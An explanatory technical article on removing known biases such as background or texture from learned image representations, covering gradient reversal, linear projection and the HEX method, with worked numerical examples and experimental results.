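# Removing a known bias from learned representations by adversarial training and projection

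## What a captured bias is and the two ways of removing it

Neural networks often base their answers on properties that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no bearing on it. Methods for removing a known bias capture one such property and delete it from the network's representation, the list of numbers into which the network converts an input before choosing an answer. For example, cows in photographs mostly appear on pasture, and *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows recognition systems identifying a cow on an alpine meadow but missing or mislabeling one on a beach. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) identifies object-background pairings, such as zebras in grassland and sharks in water, as a dominant source of the same problem in newer vision-language models like CLIP, which learn to match images with captions.

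Suppose a training set has 400 photographs of cows, 350 on grass and 50 on sand, and 400 of camels, 350 on sand and 50 on grass. The background is a bias feature, meaning a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the answer. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for such a feature, which is that changing it should not change the right answer. For example, a frog carried from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. The 700 photographs whose background points to the right label are called bias-aligned examples, and the other 100, whose background points to the wrong label, are called bias-conflicting examples. Both terms appear in *Learning from Failure* (2020).

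A classifier that ignores the animal and answers "cow" whenever it detects grass gets 700 of the 800 right, or 87.5%. It would do about as well on new photographs with the same mix. This is its in-distribution accuracy, meaning its accuracy on test data with the same link between bias and label as the training data. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on test data in which the bias feature is independent of the label, for instance with equal numbers of each animal on each background. The same classifier scores 50% on such data, which is chance level. Researchers who split one dataset at random into training and test sets measure only in-distribution accuracy.

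Nothing in ordinary training discourages the shortcut. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, explains that when several cues fit the training data equally well, networks tend to learn the simpler one, for example colour rather than shape. It also describes cases where the data cannot show which cue the designer intended. If all 800 photographs were bias-aligned, "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" would divide them identically, and any remedy would need information from outside the images and their labels.

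### How this differs from domain shift

Domain shift is an older problem in machine learning that looks similar. It occurs when the test data come from a different source than the training data. For example, the training photographs might all have been taken by day and the test photographs at night. Darkness makes both animals harder to recognise, but the time of day need not indicate which animal is in the picture.

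Bahng and colleagues distinguish the two problems by what changes between training and test. Under domain shift, the frequencies of the backgrounds change, as when a network trained on frogs and birds photographed in the wild is tested on frogs and birds photographed indoors. In what they call cross-bias generalisation, the backgrounds can be as common as before, and only their pairing with the labels changes. The training data might show frogs in swamps and birds against the sky, while the test data shows frogs against the sky and birds in swamps. Every background and animal appeared in training, but the connection the network learned between them no longer holds. The distinction matters because the main adversarial technique for removing bias began as a method for handling domain shift.

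### Gradient reversal

The technique uses a network with three parts. An encoder turns the input x into a representation h. A task head predicts the label y (cow or camel) from h. An adversary, which is a second classifier, predicts the bias feature b (grass or sand) from h. The encoder and task head form the main model, and the adversary is discarded after training.

Each prediction has a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The combined objective is

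E = L_task − λ · L_adv

where λ, a positive number chosen by the designer, sets how much the removal of the bias counts against the task. The encoder and the task head change so as to lower E. The adversary changes so as to lower its own loss L_adv, which raises E. Training therefore looks for a saddle point, where neither side can improve its position by changing alone.

One training step runs as follows:

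1. The encoder computes h, and both classifiers make their predictions from it.
2. The task head adjusts its weights to lower L_task, and the adversary adjusts its weights to lower L_adv.
3. Each classifier sends a gradient back to the encoder, which indicates how a small change in each encoder weight would alter that classifier's loss.
4. A gradient reversal layer between encoder and adversary multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The encoder adds the result to the task gradient and takes an ordinary step downhill.

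The reversal layer leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard training software can handle the whole network in a single backward pass.

Suppose an encoder weight has a task gradient of 0.3 and an adversary gradient of 0.5, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. If the encoder were trained to help both classifiers, the gradients would sum to 0.8 and the weight would fall by 0.08. With the sign of the adversary's gradient flipped, they sum to −0.2 and the weight rises by 0.02, which increases the task loss a little and the adversary's loss more.

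With the usual cross-entropy loss and an unlimited adversary, the lowest possible L_adv equals the uncertainty about b that remains once h is known. An encoder that raises this value to the uncertainty about b without h has removed the bias feature completely. However, real adversaries are limited, and training may not converge. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes adversarial training as often unstable because its two objectives are opposed.

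Implementations differ in where they put λ. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) uses two weights, one on the adversary's loss and one inside the reversal layer. The first also affects how fast the adversary learns, while the second affects only the encoder. Setting either to zero stops the bias removal.

### From datasets to bias features

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the reversal layer, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) developed it at length. Their adversary predicted whether an image came from a source dataset with task labels or a target dataset without them. The reasoning rests on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving aside terms for sample size, it bounds a classifier's error on the target by its error on the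 source, plus a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, plus a term that is small only if some single classifier does well on both. A practical estimate of the second term is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate the datasets. The estimate is 2 if that classifier never errs and 0 if it errs half the time. The adversary's error rate in effect provides this estimate throughout training, and the reversed gradient pushes the estimate down.

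Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the same architecture works with a bias label in place of the dataset label. The equations stay the same, but different labels are missing. In domain adaptation, we already know which dataset each image came from, but task labels are missing. When the goal is to remove a bias, every training example has its task label, but someone has to supply the bias label, such as the image's background.

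A more serious change is that the adversary's target is now correlated with the task label. In the set of 800 photographs, an encoder that passed on only the animal would still let the adversary guess the background correctly 87.5% of the time. The reversed gradient therefore pushes the encoder to discard information that the task head needs. If every example were bias-aligned, b and y would be the same variable, and the two losses would push the encoder in exactly opposite directions. Training favors an encoder that separates animal from background only because some examples are bias-conflicting.

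*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies privacy in shared medical-image embeddings. It proves that if a representation is fully independent of the bias feature but the label is associated with that feature, no score computed from the representation can be both informative about the label and independent of the bias feature among examples that share a label. A designer who wants the representation to remain useful for the task must therefore aim for independence within each class, so that h does not reveal the background among cows or among camels. An adversary can pursue that target if it receives the true label as an extra input, because it then gains nothing by inferring the animal from h.

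### Projection

Projection edits a representation that already exists. It assumes that the bias feature lies along one direction v, an arrow of length 1. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, give some reason to expect this for backgrounds, since they treat a vision-language model's representation of a scene as roughly the sum of a foreground vector and a background vector. To delete the component of h along v, compute

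h′ = h − (vᵀh)v = (I − vvᵀ)h

Here vᵀh is the distance that h extends along v, and I is the identity matrix. The part of h perpendicular to v does not change.

Suppose each photograph's representation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the second is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A simple way to find v is to subtract the average representation on sand from the average on grass, then scale the difference to length 1. Among cows alone, the difference is (0, 2), which gives v = (0, 1). Over all 800 photographs, the grass average is (0.75, 1) and the sand average is (−0.75, −1), because most animals on grass are cows and most on sand are camels. The difference is then (1.5, 2), which gives v = (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of background and animal.

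| Photographs | Number | Before projection | v fitted among cows | v fitted on all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 350 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Cow on sand | 50 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Camel on grass | 50 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| Camel on sand | 350 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.16, 0.12) |

Removing the direction fitted among cows does what the designer hoped. Removing the direction fitted on all photographs gives grass and sand the same average, (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting a property better than a constant guess, so by that standard the removal is perfect. But the two largest groups, cows on grass and camels on sand, are now only 0.4 apart, down from 2.8, so a little noise would mix them up. The background is also still easy to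 predict among cows.

This is the linear version of the conflict that He and colleagues prove. For two equally common classes, any representation with equal averages for grass and sand satisfies

½(c₁ + c₂) = −¼(r₁ − r₂)(m₁ − m₂)

where c is the covariance between representation and background within a class, r the share of that class on grass, and m the class average. If the classes differ in their share of grass and the representation still separates their averages, the right-hand side is not zero, and some trace of the background must remain within at least one class.

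Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, accordingly describe fitting v on examples from a single class. The version they review also adds a reference point:

h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz

where z is the average of examples without the bias feature. Plain projection sets the background number to 0, a value that no photograph in the table had, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. With cows on sand as the reference, every photograph receives the value −1 instead, as if all the animals stood on sand. Delzer and Bender add that the task and bias directions need to be nearly perpendicular. If the true background direction were (0.6, 0.8), removing it would shorten the animal direction (1, 0) to 0.8 of its length.

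The formula above moves each point to the nearest position perpendicular to v. *LEACE* derives an oblique (slanted) projection, in which the spread of the data determines how far each point moves, to minimise the average squared change. Both calculations take a few matrix operations and have no adversary to destabilise them.

However, the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a property after such a projection. In the last column of the table, for example, the rule "grass if the first number is between 0 and 0.5, or below −0.5" identifies every background correctly. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn that rule during training, and gradient reversal would then train the encoder to make the rule less accurate.

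### What a method needs to know about the bias

Both techniques need someone or something to identify the bias feature. Bahng and colleagues classify methods by the knowledge they require, and a version of their scheme covers most methods in the field.

The most direct way to specify a bias is to label every example with it, such as grass or sand, the patient's sex, or the hospital that took the scan. An adversary can use these labels as its target. For projection, labels on a representative subset are often enough, since it only has to estimate a direction. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that labelling requires expert knowledge and a good deal of manual annotation. Some features can't be labelled at all, since nobody can list, for example, all the textures an image might contain.

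A designer who cannot label the feature may still be able to build a module that measures it. HEX, a method from 2019, computes texture from the gray levels of neighbouring pixels. In language tasks, the module can be a model that receives only part of the input. Grand and Belinkov's adversary is trained to answer a question about an image from the question alone, so its target is the ordinary task label and nobody has to annotate the bias. The designer must still know where in the input the bias is. The module should also not capture the information the task depends on, or the removal will take out that information too.

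Other methods rely on generating examples without the bias. Zaazou and Thomas cut objects out of their photographs and paste them onto random backgrounds, which breaks the link between object and background in the training data. This can work even when the original training set has no bias-conflicting examples, provided someone can make convincing ones. Bahng and colleagues doubt that this is often practical, because photographs of snowmobiles in deserts, for example, are expensive to collect, and synthetic images may look unreal or alter the wrong property.

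The least specific knowledge of a bias is knowing a class of models prone to it. ReBias, proposed by Bahng and colleagues, uses image networks that process only small patches at a time, so they can detect texture but hardly the outline of a whole animal. Ideally, some model in the class captures the bias fully and no model in it captures anything else. Bahng and colleagues concede that real classes will miss some of the bias and capture some of the signal, so they encourage the main model to differ from the biased models but weigh that difference against its performance on the task.

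## Texture measured by gray-level co-occurrence

A short calculation can measure the texture of a photograph. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) turned such a calculation into a bias extractor, the part of a method that captures the bias feature so that training can remove it. They tried two ways of removing the captured texture from an image classifier, gradient reversal and a projection called HEX.

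The motivating example for HEX is a classifier of facial expressions. If people in the training photographs smile more often outdoors and frown more often in airports, the surroundings predict the expression, but this link may not hold in new photographs. Many earlier methods for this problem need to know which source each training image came from, but HEX does not because its texture module uses only the pixels.

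### Counting pairs of gray levels

A gray-level co-occurrence matrix is a table of how often each pair of gray levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. In *Textural features for image classification*, Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam (1973) used texture features computed from such matrices to identify five types of sandstone under a microscope, with 89% accuracy on test images. They reached 82% on eight kinds of land use in aerial photographs and 83% on satellite images. Wang and colleagues instead use this kind of measurement to identify the texture information that a network should ignore.

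Hall-Beyer (2017), in *GLCM Texture*, works through the count on an image of 16 pixels with four gray levels, from 0 (darkest) to 3 (brightest). A similar image is:

```
0 0 1 1
0 2 2 2
0 0 1 1
2 2 3 3
```

Take each pixel together with its right-hand neighbour. The last pixel in a row has no such neighbour, so each row supplies three pairs and the image supplies 12. The top row, for example, supplies the pairs 0–0, 0–1 and 1–1. The full count is:

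| Gray level of pixel | Neighbour 0 | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the 12 pairs lie on the diagonal, where both pixels have the same gray level. Most pairs from a smooth surface fall there, while those from a rough surface spread into the off-diagonal corners.

The table does not record where in the image a pair occurred. Shuffling the four rows of the image would break up any shape that spans several rows but leave every count above unchanged. This makes the matrix a plausible texture detector that captures almost nothing about objects.

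The choice of neighbour affects which textures a co-occurrence matrix can distinguish. Kak (2024), in *Measuring Texture and Color in Images*, compares stripes with a checkerboard, pairing each pixel with the one diagonally below it to the right. The two pixels always differ in the striped images and always match in the checkerboard, so the matrix easily separates the two patterns. Vertical and horizontal stripes produce identical matrices under this pairing, but pairing each pixel with its right-hand neighbour would separate them.

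An ordinary digital image has 256 gray levels, so its co-occurrence table would have 65,536 entries. Kak notes that analysts usually merge the levels into 16 first. Wang and colleagues do the same, which reduces the table to 256 entries.

Wang and colleagues chose this matrix after comparing it with two other classic image descriptors on three collections of handwritten or printed digits. Local binary patterns (LBP) record which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is, and SURF describes the surroundings of distinctive points. For each descriptor, they measured how well a classifier could recover the digit (the content) and some property of the image's surface or origin.

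| Images | What the classifier predicts | Chance | LBP | SURF | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from four datasets | Digit | 10% | 17.9% | 56.3% | 16.4% |
| Digits from four datasets | Dataset | 25% | 52.7% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Rotated digits | Digit | 10% | 15.5% | 70.7% | 21.4% |
| Rotated digits | Angle of rotation | 10% | 12.1% | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Filtered digits | Digit | 10% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 22.0% |
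| Filtered digits | Type of filter | 10% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 49.0% |

LBP identifies filters better than the co-occurrence matrix and carries less information about rotated digits. But LBP also reveals 71% of the filtered digits, so removing everything it captures would remove much of the content too. The co-occurrence matrix never reveals more than 22% of the digits.

### The trainable version

A plain count is awkward to put inside a neural network. Counts change in jumps, so a small adjustment to the rule for counting usually has no effect at all, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Wang and colleagues therefore designed the neural gray-level co-occurrence matrix, or NGLCM, which replaces the jumps with slopes. It works in four steps:

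1. Write all the pixels of the image as one list, a.
2. Subtract from each pixel its neighbour, giving a second list, d. A pixel's gray level and this difference together determine both gray levels. The pair 0–2, for instance, becomes level 0 and difference −2.
3. Compare every entry of a with 16 thresholds φₐ, and every entry of d with another 16 thresholds φ_b, using the function s(x; φ) = min(max(x − φ, 0), 1). The result is 0 if x is at or below the threshold and 1 if x is at least one level above it, with a straight line between.
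4. Multiply the two sets of comparisons: G = s(a; φₐ) s(d; φ_b)ᵀ. Each set has 16 rows and one column per pixel, so G is a 16 × 16 table.

The sloping part of s supplies a gradient, so training can move the thresholds. Wang and colleagues state that with thresholds just below the gray levels, G would match the ordinary matrix apart from the order and scale of its entries. Each entry would actually be a running total, because s equals 1 for every pixel well above a threshold, not just for pixels at one gray level. In practice, Wang and colleagues let training put the thresholds anywhere. A small fully connected layer then converts G into a texture vector, g.

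The multiplication in step 4 sums over all pixels, so the position of each pair is lost whatever the final thresholds are. This limits what the module can learn, even when training rewards it for learning something else.

To test that restriction, Wang and colleagues trained the module to recognise digits from a mixture of four datasets: MNIST, USPS, SVHN and MNIST-M. The first two contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST-M places MNIST digits on patches of colour photographs. Training therefore rewarded only capturing content. They then tried to predict both the digit and the dataset from the module's output, using a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each number in the output as separate evidence. For comparison, they trained an ordinary one-layer network in the same way.

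| Prediction | Chance | One-layer network, learning rate 0.01 | NGLCM, learning rate 0.01 | One-layer network, learning rate 0.0001 | NGLCM, learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 25% | 68.6% | 73.8% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Digit | 10% | 44.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 14.2% |

At the higher learning rate, naive Bayes predicts the dataset more accurately from NGLCM's output than from the one-layer network's, and the digit far less accurately. At the lower rate, it predicts the dataset more accurately from the one-layer network's output, so NGLCM is not a consistently better detector of texture. NGLCM's advantage is that it leaves out most of the content at both rates, although the digit accuracies of 16.1% and 14.2% are still above chance. A stronger classifier might recover more of the content, because naive Bayes misses information that lies in combinations of output values.

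### Three outputs from one classifier

The main model's final layer, f, normally converts the encoder's representation h into one score per class. Wang and colleagues widen this layer so that it accepts h and the texture vector g side by side, then compute three sets of scores from the same weights:

- F_A = f([h, g]) uses both inputs.
- F_G = f([0, g]) uses only texture, with zeros in place of h.
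- F_P = f([h, 0]) uses only the encoder's representation, with zeros in place of g.

The network processes training images in small groups called minibatches, so each set of scores is a matrix with one row per image in the minibatch and one column per class. At test time the classifier's predictions come from F_P, so the texture module is needed only during training.

Two of the methods tested use gradient reversal. ADVE is the standard arrangement, except that the adversary predicts the texture vector g, which the module computes from the image, instead of a supplied label. ADV applies the same idea to the class scores. It trains F_P to predict the correct label while a reversed gradient pushes F_P to be independent of F_G. When texture predicts the label in the training data, F_G resembles the label, so the two objectives for F_P conflict.

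### HEX as a regression

HEX has no adversary. It computes how much of F_A the texture scores can explain, subtracts that part, and trains the network on what remains:

F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A

The formula comes from ordinary linear regression. Take the column of F_A that contains the scores for one class, and find the combination of the columns of F_G that comes closest to it. In other words, choose the coefficients β that minimise the squared length of

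F_A⁽ᵏ⁾ − F_Gβ

where k denotes the class. At the minimum, the leftover must be perpendicular to every column of F_G, since otherwise a change in β could shorten it further. This condition is F_Gᵀ(F_A⁽ᵏ⁾ − F_Gβ) = 0, and its solution is

β = (F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_GᵀF_A⁽ᵏ⁾

Subtracting F_Gβ from the column gives the regression residual, which is the corresponding column of F_L. Repeating this for each class gives the full formula.

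Wang and colleagues point out that the difference F_A − F_G, though simpler to calculate, can still be correlated with F_G. If a column of F_A contains three times the texture score, subtracting the score once leaves twice the score in the column. Regression estimates the factor of three and removes the full contribution.

A case with four images and two classes shows what the formula does. One column of scores is enough here, with positive numbers for one class and negative numbers for the other. Let the labels be (1, 1, −1, −1) and the texture scores be (1, −1, 1, −1), so that texture agrees with the label on two images and disagrees on the other two. Suppose the network's combined score is twice the label plus the texture:

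F_A = 2 × (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (3, 1, −1, −3)

The regression coefficient is F_GᵀF_A / F_GᵀF_G. The numerator is 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4 and the denominator is also 4, so β = 1. Subtracting the texture scores once leaves

F_L = (2, 2, −2, −2)

This is exactly twice the label. The texture has gone and the label has survived.

If the texture scores equal the labels, (1, 1, −1, −1), the same rule gives F_A = (3, 3, −3, −3) and β = 3, and the residual is (0, 0, 0, 0). Regression cannot separate the part of the score that came from texture from the part that came from content, so it removes both.

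Most datasets fall between these extremes. If r is the correlation between texture and label, and the two classes are equally common, the same rule leaves a score of size 2(1 − r) on bias-aligned images and 2(1 + r) on bias-conflicting ones. For the 800 photographs of cows and camels, with grass as the texture, r = 0.75, so the scores would be 0.5 for the 700 bias-aligned photographs and 3.5 for the other 100. The rule keeps every sign correct but removes most of the score from the bias-aligned photographs.

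### What the projection leaves alone

The projection (I − vvᵀ)h edits each image's features independently of the other images. HEX instead uses a projection matrix with one row and one column per image in the minibatch. With 100 images and seven classes, this is a 100 × 100 matrix that mixes the scores of different images.

An image's corrected score depends on the other images in the set, as the four-image example shows. In both versions, the first image has label 1, texture score 1 and combined score 3. After projection, its score is 2 in one version and 0 in the other because the other three images differ.

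Using F_P at test time is convenient partly because it needs no other images. But the method does not project F_P, so the removal that the formula guarantees during training does not carry over to the classifier's final scores.

If the final layer is linear, as in the Office experiment described below, F_A is F_P plus F_G, apart from a constant. Projection deletes F_G, so the network trains on the part of F_P that texture cannot explain. Suppose that in the first version of the example F_P were 2 × label + 5 × texture, or (7, −3, 3, −7). The projection would still leave (2, 2, −2, −2), and the loss would be the same as if F_P contained no texture. At test time, this F_P would misclassify the second and third images.

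HEX therefore removes the reward for using texture but does not penalise its use. It does not encourage a network that begins with little reliance on texture to rely on it more. If the network already relies on texture, HEX does not directly discourage this, whereas an adversary would. Experiments are needed to determine whether F_P ends up free of texture.

Wang and colleagues also tested two variants. HEX-ALL answers with F_L at test time. HEX-ADV adds a second loss that trains F_G to predict the label, which encourages the module to capture texture relevant to the task. Despite its name, HEX-ADV does not use gradient reversal. They saw no significant difference among the three forms on their synthetic datasets, so they adopted the fastest, which answers with F_P.

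The regression also constrains the size of the minibatch, and Wang and colleagues recommend using more images than classes. With as many images as classes, the columns of F_G can usually reproduce any scores exactly, so the residual is zero whether or not the scores depend on texture. With fewer images than classes, F_GᵀF_G has no inverse and the formula fails. An even larger minibatch is better, since 32 images with 31 classes would normally leave only one dimension in which the scores could vary.

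For tasks with hundreds or thousands of classes, the HEX paper derives a version of the method that adds a small number to the diagonal of F_GᵀF_G, which guarantees an inverse. It estimates that number by heteroscedastic regression, from which HEX takes its name. The estimate proved slow and sensitive to noise in practice, so the paper recommends larger minibatches instead.

### Faces on correlated backgrounds

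The experiment closest to the original worry about smiles and airports used a database of six animated characters showing seven expressions, with more than 1,000 images for each character and expression pair. Wang and colleagues placed seven different backgrounds behind the faces. The background was correlated with the expression in the training images (50% of the total) and validation images (30%) but independent of it in the test images (20%), so the test measured unbiased accuracy.

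The experiments used ten versions of the dataset with different strengths of correlation, with every image reduced to 28 × 28 gray pixels. The baseline was a small convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Every method used the learning rate chosen to suit this baseline and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Each experiment was repeated five times.

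Most methods did well when the correlation was weak. As the correlation grew, most lost accuracy on the test set, while ADV and HEX stayed relatively stable. The comparison included the domain-adversarial network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues and information dropout, which adds noise to a representation to limit how much information it can hold.

Wang and colleagues also tested the texture module by replacing NGLCM with a one-layer network and keeping the projection. Accuracy then fell faster than with any other method as the correlation grew. They attribute this to the one-layer network capturing the expression as well as the background, so that HEX removed both. This fits the earlier digit test, where the one-layer network revealed far more content than NGLCM.

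The results may understate what HEX and ADV can do. For each method, Wang and colleagues reported the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy, and the validation images had the same correlation as the training images. The selection therefore favored networks that used the background.

### Filtered digits

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to learn surface statistical regularities*, asked whether image networks succeed by learning concepts or by using superficial cues that training and test images share. They altered images with Fourier filters, which break an image into waves of different frequencies and remove some of them. This changes the surface of the image but leaves what it depicts recognisable to people.

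Wang and colleagues applied two such filters, one radial and one random, to the handwritten digits of MNIST, which gave three surface patterns including the unaltered images. They used two patterns for training and validation and kept the third for testing. In one arrangement, the pattern was independent of the digit. In the other, digits 0 to 4 had one pattern and digits 5 to 9 had the other, so knowing the pattern halved the number of possible digits.

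When the patterns were independent of the digits, the best method overall was a variant of HEX that kept the projection but replaced NGLCM with a one-layer network. When pattern and digit were linked, HEX tied for first with a network that had the NGLCM module but no projection. In those cases, much of the benefit seems to come from having a texture module next to the encoder, with or without the projection. The module may absorb the texture signal so that the encoder doesn't have to learn as much of it.

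The projection did help in the hardest case, where the training patterns were linked to the digits and the test images had the random filter. HEX clearly outperformed the other methods there. However, this case does not test bias removal alone, because the test images have a surface pattern that never appeared in training. A method can fail because the link has changed or because the pattern is unfamiliar.

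### Office objects

The Office dataset contains images of 31 kinds of objects from three sources: Amazon product pictures, DSLR photographs and webcam images. Wang and colleagues used it to examine the projection separately from the trainable module. They described each image by 800 SURF features and 256 entries of an ordinary co-occurrence matrix. The baseline was a two-layer network given only the SURF features. For HEX, they added a small layer that reduced the co-occurrence entries to 32 numbers, and they widened the final layer to accept these numbers.

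Wang and colleagues trained on two sources and tested on the third, with five runs for each combination:

| Training sources | Test source | Baseline | HEX | HEX-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and webcam | DSLR | 40.5% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| DSLR and webcam | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| Amazon and DSLR | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% | 15.1% |

HEX beats the baseline in only one of the three cases, which Wang and colleagues argue is to be expected. The DSLR and webcam images have similar backgrounds, so a classifier that has learned the backgrounds from one source can use them on the other. Amazon images look different, so a classifier that ignores the background should do better on them.

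The argument is reasonable, but it was made after the results were known and rests on three comparisons. The loss on webcam images is also about as large as the variation between runs. A direct test would change the backgrounds while keeping the objects the same, as the experiment with faces did.

The choice of test-time output can also matter a great deal. In the table, HEX-ALL, which uses the projected scores for its predictions, falls far below HEX in all three cases, although the two performed about equally well on the synthetic datasets. HEX-ADV has the same averages as HEX.

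### Rotated digits

Wang and colleagues next compared their methods with others on two standard benchmarks. The sources in these benchmarks differ in appearance, but nobody has deliberately linked appearance to the label, so they test domain shift more than bias.

The first benchmark used 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, plus five copies of the set rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. The images at each angle served in turn as the test set. Most competing methods were given the angle of each training image, while HEX and ADV were not.

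| Method | Unrotated | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 86.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| CrossGrad | 88.3 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| HEX | 90.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 95.8 |
| ADV | 89.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 90.4 | 95.2 |

CrossGrad, which has the highest average score of the earlier methods, creates extra training images by altering existing ones in directions that would change a classifier's prediction of their source. HEX scores half a point higher on average and lower only at 75 degrees.

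The reported average for ADV appears to be wrong. Its six accuracies add up to 575.0, as do those of HEX, so both averages should be 95.8. Projecting texture out and training against it therefore give the same average accuracy on this benchmark.

The comparison also does not show how much of the score comes from removing texture, because it has no plain network with the same design as the one inside HEX. The co-occurrence matrix identified the angle of rotation only 26.7% of the time in the earlier test of descriptors, so it captures just a small part of what distinguishes these sources.

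### Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

The second benchmark, PACS, has larger images that differ in more varied ways. It contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each method is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The main model was AlexNet, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Wang and colleagues had difficulty applying HEX to the whole of AlexNet, so they fine-tuned the network normally for ten epochs, then fixed its lower layers and trained only the top classifier with HEX for another 100. Because the fixed layers kept whatever texture information they had, any improvement had to come from the classifier using the existing features differently.

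| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.3 | 63.1 | 87.7 | 54.0 | 67.0 |
| Fusion | 64.1 | 66.8 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 70.3 |
| HEX | 66.8 | 69.7 | 87.9 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| ADV | 64.9 | 69.6 | 88.2 | 55.5 | 69.5 |

HEX improves on AlexNet by 3.2 points on average. The gain is largest for cartoons (6.6 points) and almost absent for photographs (0.2). This makes sense if AlexNet relied partly on photographic texture, which cartoons lack. But on sketches, which have even less texture, HEX gains only 2.3 points and remains behind Fusion.

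Fusion trains a separate AlexNet for each of the three training styles and combines their predictions. It is about three times as large as HEX and needs a style label for every training image. HEX matches Fusion's average accuracy without the extra size or the labels, which is the best evidence in the study that a texture module can replace such labels.

Newer methods later overtook HEX on PACS. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up from the same group, lists two with averages of 72.6% and 73.4%, though the latter also used extra data augmentation. The group also trained HEX on small colour photographs and tested it on photographs with altered colours or textures. A plain ResNet-50, a deeper and more modern network than AlexNet, averaged 63.9% and HEX 63.6%.

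PACS scores would be hard to interpret for current models anyway. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, warn that the web-scale training data of models like CLIP may already cover many benchmarks of this kind. A high score might then mean only that the model had seen many cartoons and sketches during training.

HEX is slightly ahead of ADV on PACS, level with it on rotated digits and similarly stable on the faces, so these experiments give little reason to prefer either on accuracy. HEX has a practical advantage because its basic form has no weight λ to tune. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, later replaced the texture module with one that ignores word order. In preliminary tests on language, they found gradient reversal less effective than the HEX projection.

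### Leakage, collapse and unstable training

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NGLCM captures some content. On ordinary MNIST, where training and test images look alike, HEX slightly lowers accuracy because the module learns something about the digits and the projection then removes it. The loss is small for digits, which are distinguished by the arrangement of their strokes, but it could be larger in tasks where texture is legitimate evidence. For example, a classifier trained with HEX would discard the texture information that Haralick and colleagues used to identify sandstone.

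A second failure can occur when all the parts train at once. If F_G learns nothing useful, the projection removes nothing useful either, and HEX reduces to the baseline.

The four-image example suggests why this happens. When the texture scores equal the labels, the residual is zero and the loss is high. Training can lower the loss by finding content in the images that texture cannot explain, which is what the designer wants. It can also do so by changing the texture module until its scores become (1, −1, 1, −1), or any other pattern unrelated to the label. The residual then contains the label again, even if the encoder is still getting it from texture. Minimizing the main loss thus pushes the module away from capturing the bias.

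The additional loss in HEX-ADV counteracts this by training F_G to predict the label. Wang and colleagues also devised training schedules that optimise F_P and F_G one after the other and then fix some of the weights. Of the reported experiments, only PACS uses these schedules, because they wanted to keep the method simple and the results were still good without them.

Accuracy under HEX sometimes fluctuates dramatically during training. HEX recomputes its projection for each minibatch, rather than editing a finished representation, while the encoder, the texture module and the final layer are all changing. Wang and colleagues dealt with the fluctuations by keeping the network with the highest validation accuracy, and that network generally did better than the competing methods. A designer with only biased validation images would be choosing by in-distribution accuracy, and could keep a network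 saved while it was relying on texture.

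## Local image patches

HEX can remove only the texture that its module measures. Patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), a follow-up by Wang and colleagues, replaces the texture module with a small classifier that predicts the object in an image from a single patch, and uses gradient reversal to make that classifier fail. In photographs of sea turtles and tortoises, for example, a patch of blue water predicts "turtle", although the animals differ in the shape of their shells and feet.

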